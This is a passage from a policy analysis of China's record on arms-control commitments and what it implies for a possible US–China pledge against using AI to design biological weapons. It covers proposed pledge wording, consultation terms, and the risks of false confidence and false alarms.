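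China has also accused the United States in return. In October 2021 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers issued a joint statement on strengthening the BWC that criticised American military biological activities abroad. In March 2022 Chinese spokesmen said that the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries, and demanded that it open these and its army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to examination. Many of the foreign laboratories are public health facilities that belong to the host countries and received American money to secure dangerous samples and detect outbreaks. In the November 2023 talks, American officials asked China to stop spreading false claims about this work.

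The UN's disarmament chief said in March 2022 that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, the subject of Russia's most specific allegations. China nevertheless voted that November for a Russian proposal that the Security Council investigate. Only Russia and China supported it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. China was willing to support an investigation on thin evidence when the United States was the target. It would therefore have difficulty objecting to an investigation of its own toxin research, although it could veto one in the Council.

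### Good faith or a free gesture

China has given up nothing by supporting a verification protocol since 2001. The BWC's members decide by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block a protocol, and for most of that time China could rely on the United States to do so. A government with a secret programme could safely have taken the same public position. China might also gain from a new agreement, because it has long wanted to pair stronger rules with fewer restrictions on exports of biological technology to developing countries. In 2016, it and Pakistan proposed a new export control and cooperation mechanism.

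Some evidence suggests that China's support for a biological protocol with inspections is sincere. China has held this position for more than two decades, and it already admits chemical weapons inspectors. But it might accept inspections in principle while bargaining for voting rules that make them difficult to start, as it did in the nuclear test ban talks. A biological protocol on those terms might give China's critics very little access to the military institutions they worry about.

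China could offer better evidence of good faith without waiting for a treaty or American consent. It could publish its yearly reports, as the United States does, or explain the toxin research to the governments that asked about it. It could also let foreign experts into a military laboratory, as Germany did in 2016 when it invited specialists from other BWC members to its army's microbiology institute in Munich. Chinese officials can object that this would give information to a rival that has itself refused inspections. That is a reasonable argument against opening everything, but it is a weak reason not to answer a specific question.

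The United States could also test China's support for verification with a concrete proposal. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI verification system. If the United States followed this with a draft text that opened military laboratories in both countries to inspection, China would have to accept it, bargain over it or refuse. Its reaction to the rules for military sites would be far more informative than another statement in favour of verification.

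## What the record implies for a US–China pledge on AI and biological weapons

No government has adopted a pledge not to use AI to develop biological weapons, and neither the United States nor China appears to have formally proposed one. But the two governments have made several other statements about AI since 2024, which are the best guide to how they would negotiate such a pledge and how differently they might describe it afterwards.

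### What the two governments have said about AI

A readout is one government's written account of a meeting or agreement. The table compares the American and Chinese readouts and uses officials' remarks where no readout covers a point.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same affirmation |
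| Beijing, May 2026 | The two sides would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep AI models from non-state actors | The leaders agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
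| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

In Lima both governments affirmed the same sentence, which expresses a "need" but does not promise any action. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that it took more than a year to negotiate because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would separate Beijing from Moscow. Sullivan has an interest in making his achievement look difficult, but a year of talks over one sentence still suggests that Beijing takes the wording of such statements seriously.

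The two accounts of the May 2026 summit differed in purpose. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, named a subject (best practices) and a threat (non-state actors), while the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman confirmed only that there would be talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes both. The governments also disagreed about their broader relationship. *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (Liu) compares their readouts and finds that they meant different things by "strategic stability". In May the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) based that stability on "fairness and reciprocity". Xi's version in November added "respect", a word Chinese officials often use when they want American restraint over Taiwan. Beijing has suspended arms control talks over Taiwan before, so the extra word could matter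 to an AI pledge.

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called this the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva in May 2024. After Xi's state visit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage from each government's announcement. The two are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology and the date of the next meeting, and neither defines an "incident" or mentions biology.

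"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, published the same weekend, used "AI" throughout. Washington probably reported an agreement when Xi had merely not disputed the term. If the leaders did agree on it, Beijing ignored the agreement immediately.

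The difference is larger for November. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent described their understanding on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving at least two different rules. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first rule would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the second might not.

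Beijing does not appear to have confirmed either version. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged human control of AI but does not mention military decisions or an agreement on the subject. Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026), so its appearance in November does not suggest a new concession. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not defined them.

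Bessent's announcement resembles the start of the missile dispute in 1991, when Secretary of State Baker announced a Chinese assurance that Beijing worded more weakly.

Neither government appears to have published an account of the dialogue planned for November, so it is unknown whether it covered biology. Unofficial contacts have covered the subject. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in unofficial US–China talks on AI and security, discusses shared concern about biological risks from AI.

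None of the existing statements would restrict a biological weapons programme, even if both countries observed them perfectly, because a scientist who asks an AI system to design a toxin is in full control of the system.

### What a pledge could add to the convention

A joint statement that neither country will use AI to develop biological weapons would create no new prohibition, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans such weapons however they are designed. Article I covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the convention's members have repeatedly agreed that it applies to artificially created and altered organisms. The statement could still have political value because the two countries with the most advanced AI would be reaffirming the ban.

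A more ambitious text could cover earlier-stage work. Because the convention does not mention research, a laboratory might argue that a genetic sequence on a hard drive falls outside it. A promise not to use AI to "design" agents for weapons would close much of that gap. But scientists working on defence may also want to model a dangerous variant to test a vaccine against it. A ban on all such modelling would stop work that both governments consider legitimate, while a ban on modelling "for weapons" would depend on the purpose of the work, as the convention does.

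The pledge would also need to define AI carefully. American negotiators might want it to say "super intelligence", which ordinarily means a system far more capable than any human. On that reading, the pledge would not cover a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, though such a program may be more useful to a weapons designer than a chatbot is. The phrase "artificial intelligence of any kind" would avoid a dispute over which systems are covered. The pledge should also reaffirm the whole convention, so that nobody can later claim that methods missing from the pledge are allowed.

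A pledge about state weapons would do little about terrorism, because it would not bind terrorist groups that neither government controls. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) deals with terrorism and contains no promise about state weapons programmes. Its seven priorities include technical safeguards on biological AI and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them.

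The most definite commitment in that statement concerns mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. NTI and CACDA say that nobody should ever create such organisms, and they make no exception for defence or medicine. A government pledge on mirror life would be much easier to interpret than one on biological weapons in general, because a peaceful purpose would not excuse a laboratory that made a mirror bacterium. For now, governments would also give up little by making the pledge, since nobody knows how to make such a bacterium.

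### The disagreement over seeking a pledge

Lewis, the Washington analyst who suspects China of using arms talks to slow its rivals, considers calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". He argues that governments make such agreements only after they come to fear the same danger and decide they must act on it together, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. In August 2026 he thought that China was unwilling to discuss the risks seriously and that it believed it could manage them without slowing its own development. Beijing agreed to a regular dialogue a month later, which weakens his claim about its willingness to talk, though a dialogue can continue for years without becoming serious.

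Lewis also doubts that AI changes the military case for biological weapons. He writes that they are easy to make but unpredictable, hard to deliver and liable to infect the attacker. He overlooks Japan's large-scale use of them in China when he says that nobody has used them beyond a salad bar and a subway car. His military argument is stronger. If biological weapons have little value to a state that already has nuclear weapons, China has little reason to break a pledge, but the pledge would also prevent little. AI could change this if it made an agent's effects easier to control, though no public evidence shows that it has.

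In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), Nathan Paxton, who directs its work on biological policy, worries about what each government will believe about the other. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders usually assume the worst about a rival's actions and carry suspicion from one subject into another. American politicians and AI executives talk about keeping a decisive lead in AI and denying China the benefits. Paxton argues that Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States would use superior AI for biological weapons, whatever it said, and prepare a response. Americans would then see those preparations as confirming their own fears. This is a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

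A pledge could interrupt that process by giving officials on each side a reason to question the worst explanation. But Paxton's own analysis shows why a pledge might not be enough. He writes that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. In his example, the American AI company Anthropic judged users' intentions from technical details and from their background, institution and attempts to hide who they were. In one case its model still answered a user because the research was about weakening a pathogen, which has obvious medical uses. Anthropic could see what the user had typed, but a foreign government trying to judge a military laboratory would usually have much less information.

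MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese experts to use the official dialogue to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, and how they reduce those risks. Each government would act because it saw a benefit for itself, not as part of a bargain. They reject a more ambitious proposal from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that place some limits on both countries' AI development. They also think the analyst Paul Triolo is too optimistic in hoping that the two governments could soon define red lines on biosecurity and other subjects.

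The Lima statement has been treated as a possible model because neither country's policy depended on the other's. China's record gives this approach some support. Beijing threatened to abandon its conditional 1992 promise on missiles after new American sanctions, while its unconditional no-first-use pledge has survived much worse relations. Parallel statements would also suit the Chinese government, which has long preferred to declare its intentions.

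However, their approach is better suited to addressing terrorism than state weapons. American and Chinese experts can both benefit from learning how to stop a chatbot from helping a terrorist, but they have no similar shared interest in explaining what their own military laboratories do. Even an exchange about safety tests needs limits, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon could help someone build one.

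### How closely the earlier commitments resemble a pledge

Five features of China's earlier commitments affect how useful each is as a guide to a new one: what it bans, how visible a breach would be, what China could gain, how precise the wording is and what pressure other countries could apply. The last row assumes a short joint statement without inspections.

| Commitment | What it bans | Visibility of a breach | Possible gain from a breach | Wording | Outside leverage |
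|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first use | Use | Obvious, but only in war | Very large if China were losing a war | Clear, with disputes about launch on warning | Mainly the threat of retaliation |
| Nuclear testing | A step in development | High for large tests, low for very small ones | Better warheads and computer models | Loose in the moratorium, stricter in the test ban treaty | Strong in 1996, weaker now |
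| Missile exports | Transfer to other countries | Moderate, because goods cross borders | Money and a stronger Pakistan | Precise on complete missiles from 1994, broad on parts from 2000 | Strong at first, then weaker |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Development, production and possession | Very low | Uncertain | Comprehensive, but dependent on purpose | Weak |
| AI-bioweapons pledge | Development | Very low, and almost none at the design stage | Uncertain | Still open | Weak unless Washington offers something |

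China's no-first-use pledge is the least useful comparison. It restricts a decision that one leader would make in a war, whereas an AI pledge would restrict ordinary work by scientists in peacetime. A government could sincerely intend never to start a nuclear war and still want a small secret biological programme, perhaps to find out what its rivals could do. The no-first-use pledge is relevant mainly as an example of Beijing's habit of keeping a simple formula unchanged for decades.

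The testing moratorium is a closer comparison because a test helps to develop a weapon. China has given up something of military value by not carrying out large tests, which is good evidence that it can keep a promise that requires military sacrifice. But it also knew that other countries would detect a large test. The alleged explosion of June 2020 resembles the biological case more closely, since a secret breach would have left only ambiguous traces. The public evidence about that event is inconclusive.

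Missile exports offer the best evidence on wording and enforcement. They are a weaker guide to motives, because Chinese companies sold missile parts for profit and Beijing wanted to strengthen Pakistan, whereas a secret biological weapon would have no buyer. The export record is most relevant to the government's control over institutions below it, such as universities and biotechnology companies that work with the military. It also applies to released AI models. MacCarthy and Schonander note that China's models are almost all open, which lets users download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. If a pledge banned help to others "in any way", as China's 2000 missile assurance did, an American official could accuse Beijing of a breach whenever someone misused a Chinese model. Beijing could make the same accusation about open American models, which the Trump administration encourages.

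The Biological Weapons Convention is by far the closest precedent, because the pledge would involve the same subject, the same laboratories and the same problem of judging purpose. It is also the commitment on which outsiders have the least evidence. Adding AI makes the work even harder to observe. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles but not everything an algorithm can do, and that the same model may serve both medicine and warfare.

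American leverage is weaker than it was in the 1990s, when Chinese companies wanted to launch American satellites. Washington could try to use access to advanced computer chips in the same way, but Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the best chips they were still allowed to buy, because China was trying to develop its own. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips out of the AI talks, and so would McGuire, although he wants tighter export controls.

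### How much the record should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, can show why some parts of the record matter more than others. Suppose a government is either "reliable", meaning that it keeps uninspected promises even when breaking them would pay, or "opportunistic", meaning that it breaks them when the gain outweighs the risk. The rule is:

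odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if reliable ÷ chance of the evidence if opportunistic)

The percentages below are invented to show the method, and are not estimates of China's reliability. Each row starts again from even odds.

| Evidence | Chance if reliable | Chance if opportunistic | Ratio | Probability of "reliable" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear first use since 1964 | 100% | 98% | 1.02 | 51% |
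| No large nuclear test since 1996 | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 61% |
| Missile parts reach Pakistan after the 2000 assurance | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 25% |
| American concern about biological research, without a finding of violation | 50% | 70% | 0.71 | 42% |

Sixty-two years without a Chinese nuclear first strike barely change the odds that China's government is reliable, because an opportunistic government would almost certainly have behaved the same way. China has not been close to a catastrophic defeat by a major power since it acquired nuclear weapons. The missile transfers change the odds much more, because a reliable government would probably have prevented them. In the example, a reliable government still has a 20% chance of failing, since its controls might be weak or the intelligence might be wrong.

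Multiplying all four ratios gives about 0.38, or a 28% probability that the government is reliable. That calculation wrongly treats the four cases as independent. The same leadership made several of the decisions, and much of the evidence in the missile and biological cases comes from the same American agencies, so any tendency to exaggerate would affect both. If the biological concern adds nothing once the missile evidence is known, the probability rises to 35%.

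A government may also be reliable in some areas and not in others. China could have firm control over its nuclear forces and poor control over exporters. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that conduct on missile parts is relevant to military biology, and that if it isn't, the transfers were equally likely, at 40%, under either type of government. The two chances in the missile row then become 30% and 50%, and the probability falls from 50% to about 38% instead of 25%. People who think China's record shows it to be unreliable in general and people who think each subject is separate could agree on every fact about the missiles and still make quite different forecasts.

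An opportunistic government would break an AI pledge only if it wanted the weapon. If there were a 65% chance that China is opportunistic, and a 10% chance that an opportunistic China wanted an AI-designed biological weapon, the chance of a deliberate breach would be 6.5%. Halving the chance that it wanted the weapon would reduce the risk to about 3%, while lowering the chance that China is opportunistic to 50% would reduce it only to 5%. Good vaccines and disease surveillance make a biological attack less useful, so on these figures they could matter more than anything a pledge revealed about whether China is opportunistic.

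### Wording and consultation terms that the record favours

China's missile exports changed most clearly when a promise named a specific product, as the 1994 joint statement did with complete missiles. A biological pledge cannot be as exact, because no measurement separates a weapon from a vaccine experiment. It could still name the activity, the technology and the institutions. One possible text would be:

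*Neither the United States nor China will, under any circumstances, use artificial intelligence of any kind to design, develop, produce or acquire biological agents or toxins for use as weapons. This applies to all institutions that either government owns, funds or directs, including military medical institutions. Neither government will knowingly help anyone else to do so.*

China has already accepted the phrase "under any circumstances" twice, in the 1964 pledge and in the convention. The reference to institutions would make it harder for either government to blame a university or company that worked under its direction. The mention of toxins matters because American concerns about China since 2023 have centred on them. "Knowingly" would protect a country that released an open model and later learned that a stranger had misused it, but it would also give a dishonest government an excuse.

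Both governments should publish the same text on the same day in English and Chinese, and state that both versions are equally authoritative. They issued a joint text in 1994 and still disagreed about missile parts, so this would not end every dispute, but it would at least prevent the present situation, in which an American cabinet member describes a military agreement that does not appear in the Chinese readout. Xi would be a more useful signatory than a foreign ministry official because he chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the laboratories that worry the US government.

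Consultation terms could be more useful than the promise itself, because outsiders can check whether a meeting took place. The United States says China avoided meetings on biological compliance in 2020 and 2022, but doing so broke no commitment. If a pledge required a written answer to a specific question within 60 days and a meeting within 90, silence would be a breach, and proving it would not require secret intelligence.

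The pledge should say that consultations continue during disputes over other subjects, since Beijing has suspended consultations in response to arms sales to Taiwan. China could ignore that clause, but only by publicly breaking its word. The September incident channel could carry urgent questions if the two governments agreed that "incidents" included the suspected misuse of AI in biology. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Those communications might be a better route for questions about military laboratories.

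The choice of delegates would also matter. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva meeting produced poor results partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. A meeting about toxin research would need people who know what the laboratories do and are allowed to discuss it.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials have defended AI talks by arguing that they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument to make in Washington but a bad one to make to Chinese negotiators, who already suspect that Americans use transparency to collect intelligence. Beijing would more readily accept questions limited to a named institution, a published paper or a gap in a yearly declaration than open-ended requests.

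The same duties would have to apply to the United States. Chinese officials could ask about American biological defence projects like those revealed in 2001. If American officials refused to answer because the work was secret, they could hardly object when Chinese officials did the same.

### The danger of false confidence

A pledge without any of these terms might be worse than none. The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The convention gave Soviet leaders a respectable public position while the work continued, though it did not cause the programme. That history supports DiNanno's warning to the Senate about the "illusion of security".

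After anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States could accuse Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, not just of alarming behaviour. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. A written pledge can give governments a basis for challenging suspicious activity as well as reassure them, provided that they keep looking for evidence.

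News coverage of the Shenzhen meeting shows how quickly a vague understanding can start to look firm. Udinmwen (2026) noted nine days later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Someone who read only the headline would think the two leaders had made an agreement, which Beijing does not appear to have confirmed. A headline saying that China and the United States had renounced AI-designed biological weapons would be even more reassuring, and legislators deciding whether to fund vaccines or disease surveillance might take it at face value.

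Years without a discovered breach should add little to that confidence, though they would then seem to justify it. Suppose outsiders had a 5% chance each year of detecting a secret programme. If they initially thought there was a 50% chance that no such programme existed, a year without a discovery should raise that to only about 51%. If the pledge also persuaded intelligence agencies to look less closely, the figure should rise by even less.

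False alarms are also a risk. Satellite images and a soil sample helped persuade the United States to bomb a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998. Lewis uses the case to show how hard it is to monitor biological weapons from a distance, although the American accusation concerned an ingredient for nerve gas. Washington would add a pledge on AI and biology to the promises it assesses each year, and Beijing would have another accusation to reject. Unless the two governments could ask each other questions and get answers, ordinary defensive research could look like a violation, and the pledge would worsen the mistrust that Paxton wants to reduce.

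Negotiators also have limited time. If one uncontroversial sentence about nuclear weapons took more than a year, a sentence about biological weapons could take the new AI dialogue just as long. During that year, both governments could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, as NTI and CACDA recommend. Outsiders can read such a law and, with the authorities' permission, place test orders to see whether companies obey it. Screening would make it harder for terrorists, whom both governments say they fear, to obtain biological weapons, but it would not stop a government that makes its own DNA.
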